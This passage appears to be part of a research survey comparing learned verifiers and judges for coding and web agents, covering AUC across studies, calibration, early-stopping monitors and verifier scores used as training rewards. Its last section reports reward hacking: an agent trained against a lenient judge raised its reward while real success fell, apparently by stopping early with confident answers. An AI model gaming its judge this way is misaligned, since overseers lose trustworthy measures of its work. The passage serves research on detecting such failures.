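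Training on SWE-Gym and SWE-smith together almost matched training on SWE-rebench, although each was clearly worse alone. Variety seems to make up for weaker data, unless the combined set did better because it was larger. But adding either collection to SWE-rebench slightly lowered the AUC, so more variety doesn't always help. None of the rows isolates the effect of unfamiliar repositories. Isolating it would require holding out whole repositories, keeping the agent and scaffold fixed, and comparing the results with those on repositories in the verifier's training data.

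### Two studies of the same verifiers

Two verifiers tested by Shum and colleagues did much worse when Zeng and colleagues tested them. All the test tasks come from SWE-bench Verified.

| Verifier | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max | Several agents, in Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.718 | 0.776 | 0.752 | 0.610 |
| DeepSWE | 0.732 | 0.758 | 0.740 | 0.667 |

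The SWE-Gym verifier's AUC of 0.61 is unlikely to be due to chance. With 250 successes and 250 failures, the standard error is about 0.025, so the true value is probably between 0.56 and 0.66.

A change of agent could explain some of the drop. Zeng and colleagues used runs from several unnamed models. But the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC varied by only 0.06 among the three agents in the other study, so the effect of changing agents would have to be unusually large to explain the whole drop.

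The selection of runs may matter more. Balancing successes and failures doesn't change the AUC by itself, because the AUC compares a random success with a random failure, however many there are of each. But the AUC can depend on which tasks the runs come from. Shum and colleagues used 32 runs on every task, so a verifier could get a high AUC by recognising easy tasks. If a test set instead contains one success and one failure from each task, a verifier that can only recognise easy tasks gets 0.5. Zeng and colleagues drew 500 runs from a benchmark of 500 tasks but don't say how many came from each task.

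Most of the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC on Flash's runs may come from recognising easy tasks. If so, its AUC would be lower on a sample where task difficulty was a weaker cue, and that lower figure would better indicate how well the verifier selects among runs of the same task.

The treatment of long runs is another possible cause. In the length experiment, only 12.5% of runs fit within 32,000 tokens. These are probably Max's runs, of which 67% succeed. Suppose a verifier ranks the runs it can read perfectly and gives all the others the same score. If a is the share of successes that it can read and b the share of failures, then:

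highest possible AUC = 1 − ½ × (1 − a) × (1 − b)

The AUC is largest when all the readable runs are failures, so that a = 0 and b = 0.125 ÷ 0.33 = 0.38. It is then 0.69, below the 0.752 that Shum and colleagues report for the SWE-Gym verifier on Max's runs, so they must have shortened the long runs, left them out, or let the verifier read more than its usual limit. Zeng and colleagues don't say what they did with long runs either. If they cut off the ends, the verifier would have missed the last edits and test results.

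Half of the runs in Zeng and colleagues came from SWE-agent, whereas the SWE-Gym verifier learned from OpenHands runs. If both scaffolds have the same share of successes, a quarter of the success–failure pairs are both from OpenHands, a quarter are both from SWE-agent, and half are mixed. Suppose the verifier has an AUC of 0.75 on OpenHands pairs, 0.5 on SWE-agent pairs, and something halfway on the mixed ones. The overall AUC is then:

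0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.625

A new scaffold could therefore explain almost the whole drop only if the verifier were useless on SWE-agent runs. Publishing the AUC for each scaffold would settle this. Dockerless should be less sensitive to the scaffold than the older verifiers because it reads the patch instead of the run, and a patch looks the same whichever scaffold produced it.

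The DeepSWE verifier's AUC fell less, by 0.07 to 0.09 compared with 0.11 to 0.17. It accepts longer runs and reads the final patch, so long runs and unfamiliar formats should affect it less. The published figures can't separate the causes of these drops, so an AUC from one paper is a poor guide to how well the same verifier will work on another team's runs.

### Websites, desktops and phones

The runs in the OSReward benchmark come from Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models. All four families also supplied training runs for OS-Shepherd, so the benchmark doesn't test it on new kinds of agent. Sun and colleagues therefore compared OS-Shepherd's verdicts with the hand-written checks of OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, whose tasks and runs they kept out of training.

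However, the environments were not entirely new. In the training data, 2,218 of the 321,631 verdicts come from runs on WebArena's sites. The Ubuntu machines build on OSWorld's set-up, and all the phone runs come from OpenMobile, an open-source collection based on AndroidWorld's environment. The test therefore shows more about new tasks than about new platforms. Testing a new platform would mean, for example, training the model without any phone runs and then having it judge them.

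Web-Shepherd, the model that scores proposed actions, provides some evidence that a verifier can work on new websites. It learned from demonstrations on real websites and then improved an agent on WebArena's copies.

Both sizes of OS-Shepherd agreed with the checks more often than any general open model, including one with 397 billion parameters, on all three benchmarks. On WebArena they did about as well as the frontier models. The ability to catch failures carried over most clearly. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where most runs succeed, the 9-billion-parameter model caught far more failed runs than the general Qwen models, which accepted nearly everything. The Qwen models were lenient at every size from 30 to 397 billion parameters, so OS-Shepherd's strictness comes from its training.

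Most runs on WebArena fail, so a lenient judge can be less accurate than one that rejects everything. If 75% of runs fail and a judge accepts every success but catches only 60% of the failures, its accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70%, compared with 75% for rejecting everything. On WebArena, OS-Shepherd's base model was below the reject-everything baseline, and the trained model was well above it.

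Sun and colleagues report, though, that training raised balanced accuracy from 79.4% to 86.3% on OSReward but left it roughly flat on the outside benchmarks. The main change there was that the trained model caught more failures but rejected more successful runs, much as if the cut-off had been raised. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where most runs succeed, that trade alone would lower agreement with the checks. OS-Shepherd agreed with the checks more often than its base model did, so its judgment probably improved somewhat there too.

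Some of the agreement between judges and checks may come from shared mistakes. An overly strict check fails runs that did the task, and a strict judge can wrongly fail the same runs. This matters most on OSWorld, where the checks and the judges disagree most. People would have to label a sample of the disputed runs to show how much of OS-Shepherd's gain is real.

### Recalibrating on a small labelled sample

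Training on runs from many agents is one way to prepare for new ones, though the experiments above show only a small benefit. Another is to collect some labelled runs from the new agent and adjust the verifier's scores to them. The correction described earlier needs only the agent's success rate. With labelled runs, one can also correct scores that are too extreme:

corrected log-odds = a × log-odds + b

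The log-odds are the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). The constant b moves all the scores up or down, and a stretches or compresses them. Suppose 70% of the runs that a verifier scores 0.95 succeed, and 40% of those it scores 0.5. Setting a = 0.43 and b = −0.41 adjusts both scores to match those success rates. The same values change a score of 0.8 to 0.55 and a score of 0.1 to 0.21.

The sample of labelled runs must be large enough to give a useful estimate of the success rate. With 100 runs, the estimate is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. If people label them as carefully as in OSReward, at 47 minutes per run, the labelling takes about 78 hours and has to be repeated for the next agent.

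This correction can calibrate a verifier's scores on a new agent. Like the earlier correction, it doesn't change the AUC or the choice among attempts as long as a is positive, so a verifier with an AUC of 0.61 gets no better at telling good runs from bad.

### Limiting false alarms

A labelled sample can also provide a guaranteed limit on how often a monitor stops runs that would have succeeded. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to decide when to stop a run that seems to be failing, and it works with any verifier that scores each step.

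Such a limit is difficult to get because the monitor checks the run again after each step. If every check wrongly stopped 5% of good runs, independently of the others, 20 checks would stop 64% of them. Sadhuka and colleagues avoid this by treating the whole run as a single test:

1. They collect runs with known outcomes, have the verifier score every step, and split the runs into two groups.
2. On the first group, they fit a small classifier for each step, which estimates the chance of success from the scores so far.
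3. They turn this chance into a measure of evidence against the run, using the formula below.
4. On the second group, they take the highest evidence that each successful run ever reached, and set the stopping threshold so that few successful runs go above it.

The evidence after step t is:

M_t = (chance of failure ÷ chance of success) × (share of successes ÷ share of failures)

The first bracket comes from the classifier and the second from the labelled runs. Suppose 60% of the labelled runs succeeded, and the classifier gives a new run a 20% chance of success after its fifth step. Then M₅ = (0.8 ÷ 0.2) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 6, so scores like these are six times as common in failing runs as in successful ones.

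The classifier only estimates M_t, so Sadhuka and colleagues choose the threshold from the second group, with a margin for sampling error. If M_t were exact, they wouldn't need the second group, because in theory at most 5% of successful runs would ever reach 20 and at most 10% would ever reach 10. With 100 successful runs and a 10% limit on false alarms, they would take the highest estimate of M_t from each run and set the threshold at the 96th-lowest. Only four runs then go above it, which gives at least 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is no more than 10%. At that confidence, a 10% limit requires at least 29 successful runs and a 5% limit at least 59. With fewer, the method never stops a run.

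Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with three agents. It caught more failing runs than alternatives such as a fixed cut-off on the verifier's score, and it kept closer to the limit on false alarms. On one dataset, stopping runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's original accuracy while using 80% of the tokens.

The limit applies to false alarms, so a poor verifier can meet it and still miss most failures. Swapping the roles of success and failure limits the number of accepted failures instead, but a poor verifier will then stop many good runs. The same method of choosing a threshold also works for a verifier that scores only finished runs, because each run then has one score.

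The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the labelled ones. If a new agent takes more steps, each good run has more chances to cross the threshold, so a threshold set on an older agent's runs may stop more good runs than the limit allows. Harder repositories could have the same effect if the verifier scores good runs lower there. In either case, resetting the threshold requires new labelled runs, which are hardest to get in repositories without tests.

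## What happens when a verifier's score becomes the training reward?

A good verifier can train a coding agent about as well as test results can, and adding its score to the test result raised the success rate by three points in one experiment. A poor verifier can make training collapse, even if it selects attempts as well as a good one does. With web agents, a lenient judge has led to rewards rising while success rates fell. The harm from bad rewards has been large, but most differences between good ones are small enough to be due to chance.

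### Why training needs more than a good first choice

For selection, a verifier only has to rank one correct attempt first. Training uses the score of every attempt. The usual method works as it did for OS-Shepherd: the agent makes several attempts at the same task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each attempt gets a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

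Here are four invented attempts at one task:

| Attempt | True outcome | Verifier's score | Weight from the verifier | Weight from the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | success | 0.95 | +1.41 | +1 |
| 2 | success | 0.30 | −1.21 | +1 |
| 3 | failure | 0.70 | +0.40 | −1 |
| 4 | failure | 0.45 | −0.61 | −1 |

Selecting the highest-scoring attempt works here because it picks attempt 1, which was correct. But using the same scores as rewards steers the agent away from attempt 2, which was also correct, and towards attempt 3, which failed.

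Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between scores. If all four attempts fail and score 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.05, the last one gets a weight of +1.63, a higher weight than attempt 1 in the table, which was correct. Test results would give all four the same reward, so the agent would learn nothing from this task.

Training also changes the mix of runs that the verifier scores. Suppose the verifier gives an agent's correct runs 0.7 and its ordinary failures 0.3, but overrates a rare kind of failure at 0.9. Suppose also that each update multiplies each kind's share of the runs by e^score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

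| Updates | Correct | Ordinary failures | Overrated failures | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58% | 2% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 72% | 2% | 26% | 0.75 |
| 20 | 27% | 0% | 73% | 0.85 |
| 30 | 5% | 0% | 95% | 0.89 |

At the start of training, this verifier has an AUC of 0.97, because only 2 in 60 failures score above the correct runs. The success rate nearly doubles and then falls to 5%, but the average score rises throughout, so the reward alone would not reveal the decline.

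### Two verifiers that select equally well

Shum and colleagues found that two verifiers selected attempts almost equally well but had different effects when used as training rewards. Training improved smoothly with verifier A and collapsed with verifier B.

A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error on Qwen3-Coder-Max's runs was about a third of B's. Shum and colleagues also plotted the scores of 32 runs on each of eight randomly chosen tasks. A mostly gave successes high scores and failures low ones, while B's scores for successes and failures overlapped.

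They conclude that a reward model needs a high AUC and good calibration. AUC matters because whenever a failed run scores above a successful one, training reinforces the failure more than the success. The share of pairs misranked this way was about 10 percentage points higher with B.

The argument for calibration is weaker. Shum and colleagues derive that a perfectly calibrated verifier gives the agent the same average update as true outcomes would, but this holds only if, among runs with the same score, the successes and failures don't differ in what the agent did. A verifier that gives every run the same score can be perfectly calibrated, as shown earlier, but an agent learns nothing from it.

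Some calibration errors also cancel out. If a verifier scores every attempt 0.2 too low, the group average also falls by 0.2, so each attempt's weight stays the same. Calibration errors therefore matter mainly when they differ between attempts at the same task, for example when a verifier overrates one kind of failure.

B had both a worse AUC and worse calibration, so the experiment can't show which one caused the collapse. The training weights depend on the order and spacing of scores within each task, so the pooled AUC isn't quite the right measure.

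### Adding the score to the test result

For the main experiment, Shum and colleagues combined the score from their finished verifier, SWE-RM, with the test result:

- If the tests pass, reward = 1 + score.
- If the agent doesn't finish, reward = −0.5 + score.
- Otherwise, reward = score.

A passing run therefore earns between 1 and 2, and a finished run that fails the tests earns between 0 and 1, so a failed run can't outscore a passing one, however wrong the verifier is. If the tests are right, this reward gives the four attempts in the first table weights of +1.47, +0.34, −0.69 and −1.12, all with the correct sign. The verifier can only affect the ranking of runs with the same test result. For example, it can reward a near miss more than a hopeless attempt, or a sound patch more than an incorrect one that also passes the tests.

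The agent was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on recorded agent runs. It made 16 attempts at each training task, and the researchers left out tasks that were too easy or too hard. They then tested it with one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified task. The agent solved 54.8% of these tasks when its training reward combined test results with the verifier's score, compared with 51.8% when the reward used test results alone.

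The difference is 15 tasks out of 500. If the two agents got different results on 100 tasks, chance alone would typically shift the difference by about ten tasks either way, so this result is suggestive but not conclusive.

The agent improved slowly and levelled off early when trained with tests alone. With SWE-RM alone, it improved faster at first but did less well later on, which Shum and colleagues attribute to inaccurate scores. Another possible explanation is that the agent was drifting towards runs that SWE-RM overrates.

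They then tested the trained agents on other benchmarks. The last column covers Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The last row uses a verifier trained on only 5,000 of Claude's runs. This verifier selected attempts about as well as SWE-RM but had a lower AUC and worse calibration.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
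| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests alone | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The combined reward scores highest on all four benchmarks, 1.5 to 2.5 points above tests alone. Leading on all four is weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because each row is a single trained agent, and one that came out of training slightly better by luck would lead on all of them. SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone. The poorly calibrated verifier lowered scores by 8 to 15 points compared with tests alone, a much larger effect than the combined reward's gain.

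### Dockerless as a filter

Filtering training data is easier for a verifier than supplying rewards. Researchers usually apply the filter once, so the agent has no chance to adapt to the verifier's mistakes. Zeng and colleagues tried Dockerless in both roles.

As a filter, Dockerless scored the final patches of 16,000 runs that an agent had made in a bare Linux image. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the 4,000 runs with the highest scores and compared the result with other choices of training data:

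| Training data | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| All 16,000 runs | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| 4,000 random runs | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
| 4,000 runs chosen by Dockerless | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| 4,000 runs from full environments with tests | 60.0% | 48.3% | 33.9% |

Training on unfiltered runs didn't help. Models trained on the runs that Dockerless chose scored 2.4 to 3.4 points higher on all three benchmarks than models trained on random runs, so its selection probably helps. But on the multilingual benchmark, models trained on random runs scored 3.0 points higher than models trained on the full set, although the runs came from the same pool. The smaller amount of training may explain some of that gap, but the result shows that gaps of this size can arise without a better choice of runs.

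The results for Dockerless and the test-based selection are too close to show which is better. The comparison also changes more than the selection method, because the agent could install and run the project in the full environments. This seems to matter for some languages. Over the three benchmarks combined, the agent trained on runs from full environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust and 13.3 points higher on C, while the two agents were within 2.5 points of each other on Python, Go, JavaScript, Java and PHP. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the agent learns from compiler errors, which it can see only in a full environment.

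### Dockerless as a reward

Zeng and colleagues took the model already trained on data selected by Dockerless and trained it for 50 steps of reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per issue. The reward was the average of two Dockerless scores. For comparison, they also trained the same starting model with rewards from the DeepSWE verifier and with rewards from tests.

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Pro |
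|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

Zeng and colleagues report that the agent trained with Dockerless performs close to the one trained with tests, but neither improved much on the starting model. On SWE-bench Verified, reinforcement learning with Dockerless added seven tasks out of 500 and training with tests added nine. On SWE-bench Pro, Dockerless added nothing and tests added 0.4 points. Because even tests, the best available reward, gained so little, this comparison can't show whether Dockerless is nearly as good a reward or much worse. A longer training run, or one from a weaker starting model, would be a harder test of Dockerless.

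Using Dockerless first to filter the training data and then as the reward raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 59.6% to 62.0%. On the multilingual benchmark the rate rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, and most of that gain came from the filtered data. When Zeng and colleagues tested the agents in the bare Linux image used for training, the gains over the original model were 3.6, 4.0 and 4.6 points on the three benchmarks.

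Training with the DeepSWE verifier neither helped the agent nor caused a collapse like the one with Shum and colleagues' verifier B. A weak reward can evidently leave an agent roughly where it started, at least over 50 steps. Dockerless read the human fix for every training issue, so these results don't show how well it would work as a reward on issues that have no human fix.

### Judges as rewards for web agents

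Tasks on live websites rarely have tests, so web agents depend more heavily on learned rewards. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on live websites. The agent first learned from 412 successful runs by a larger model, then practised on about 2,200 tasks, with five attempts at a time.

Rules assigned a reward of −1 to runs that ended in repeated formatting errors, and 0 to runs that reached the step limit or stopped without an answer. A judge gave each remaining run 1 or 0 based on the task, the agent's answer, three recent screenshots and a list of the agent's actions with their effects on the page.

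The default judge was GPT-4.1, which cost about $545 for the 43,200 verdicts in a typical training run. To replace it, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on GPT-4.1's verdicts and reasons for 12,500 agent runs. The smaller judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 other runs. The table compares agents trained with each judge. DeepShop is a set of shopping tasks.

| Agent | WebVoyager (595 tasks) | Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks) | DeepShop (150 tasks) |
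|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.2% | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| Trained with GPT-4.1 as judge | 74.1% | 67.0% | 64.0% |
| Trained with the 8B judge | 68.9% | 67.3% | 68.7% |

Yang and colleagues report averages of 68.4% with GPT-4.1 and 68.3% with the 8B judge, but these give the 150 DeepShop tasks as much weight as the 595 WebVoyager tasks. Weighting every task equally gives 70.6% and 68.4%, compared with 54.8% before reinforcement learning. Training with the 8B judge therefore produced most of the gain achieved with GPT-4.1, though perhaps not all of it.

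The gains are harder to interpret because prompted judges also score these benchmarks. WebVoyager and DeepShop use GPT-4o, and Online-Mind2Web uses o4-mini. In tests by Rosset and colleagues, WebVoyager's judge was very lenient when run with GPT-4o. An agent trained on rewards from GPT-4.1 may have become better at getting high scores from similar judges as well as at the tasks. Yang and colleagues examined 100 of their agent's failed runs, but any falsely accepted runs would be among those marked as successes.

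*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o's verdicts as the reward for agents that practised on locally hosted websites. GPT-4o agreed with people on 88% of verdicts. Training with both demonstrations and reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average success rate on three live benchmarks from 24.8% to 35.6%, though prompted judges also scored these benchmarks.

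Hand-written checks give firmer evidence, at least for judges used as filters. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro invent 3,000 tasks on WebArena's sites and write a hint about the expected result of each, such as the name of a file that should exist afterwards. Gemini then attempted the tasks without the hints and used the hints to judge its runs. They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on the 2,322 runs that passed.

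On 381 human-written WebArena tasks, the model's success rate rose from 31.0% to 41.5%, an increase of about 40 tasks. WebArena's own checks scored the tasks, so the agent can't have improved simply by learning to get high scores from a judge. Lù and Reddy report that the judge's filtering contributed to the gain. A hint gives the judge something specific to check for, much as the human fix does for Dockerless.

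### Agents that learn to satisfy the judge

An agent is reward hacking when it raises its reward without getting better at the task. Yang and colleagues saw this when they used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge without fine-tuning it. The agent earned higher rewards during training than agents trained with the other two judges, but had a much lower success rate on Online-Mind2Web.

The likely cause is a lenient judge. A larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-30B, accepted more than half of the failed runs in OSReward. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, a run that reaches the step limit gets no reward, while a run that ends with an answer goes to the judge. If the judge accepts most answers, stopping early with a confident answer brings more reward than continuing to work on a hard task. The training curves alone aren't enough to confirm that the agent learned to do this.

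Yang and colleagues could detect the problem because GPT-4.1 graded the runs in this comparison. If an agent had instead learned to exploit a weakness of GPT-4.1, the comparison would have missed it. The fine-tuned judge would miss it too, since it learned from GPT-4.1's verdicts. To find such exploits, people or hand-written checks would have to grade some of the runs that the judge accepted.

In other experiments, Yang and colleagues updated the agent three times on each batch of runs instead of twice. The reward stayed high, but the success rate peaked early and then declined, which they attribute to relying too much on old runs.

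In another experiment, Yang and colleagues repeatedly collected runs, kept only those the judge accepted, and trained the agent to imitate them. The success rate fell below 30%, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point raised it above 50%. They conclude that imitating successful runs isn't enough. The judge's mistakes may have contributed, because in each round the agent imitated any failed runs the judge had accepted and could then produce more of them. Lù and Reddy filtered their data only once, so mistakes couldn't build up this way.

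Fine-tuning the judge on GPT-4.1's verdicts prevented the visible reward hacking, even though 27% of the runs the fine-tuned judge accepted on AgentRewardBench were failures according to expert labels. This figure probably overstates its error rate during training, because the benchmark's runs lack the messages about each action's effect that the judge normally receives. Training can evidently work despite many judging errors, as long as the agent doesn't learn to cause them.

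The judge may have held up partly because Yang and colleagues trained it on runs collected while agents were practising on live websites, so it had probably seen many of the failures that such practice produces. Zainullina and colleagues similarly suggested retraining coding critics on the runs that the critics' guidance produces. But the agent's behaviour keeps changing as training continues, so the judge may need new labels.
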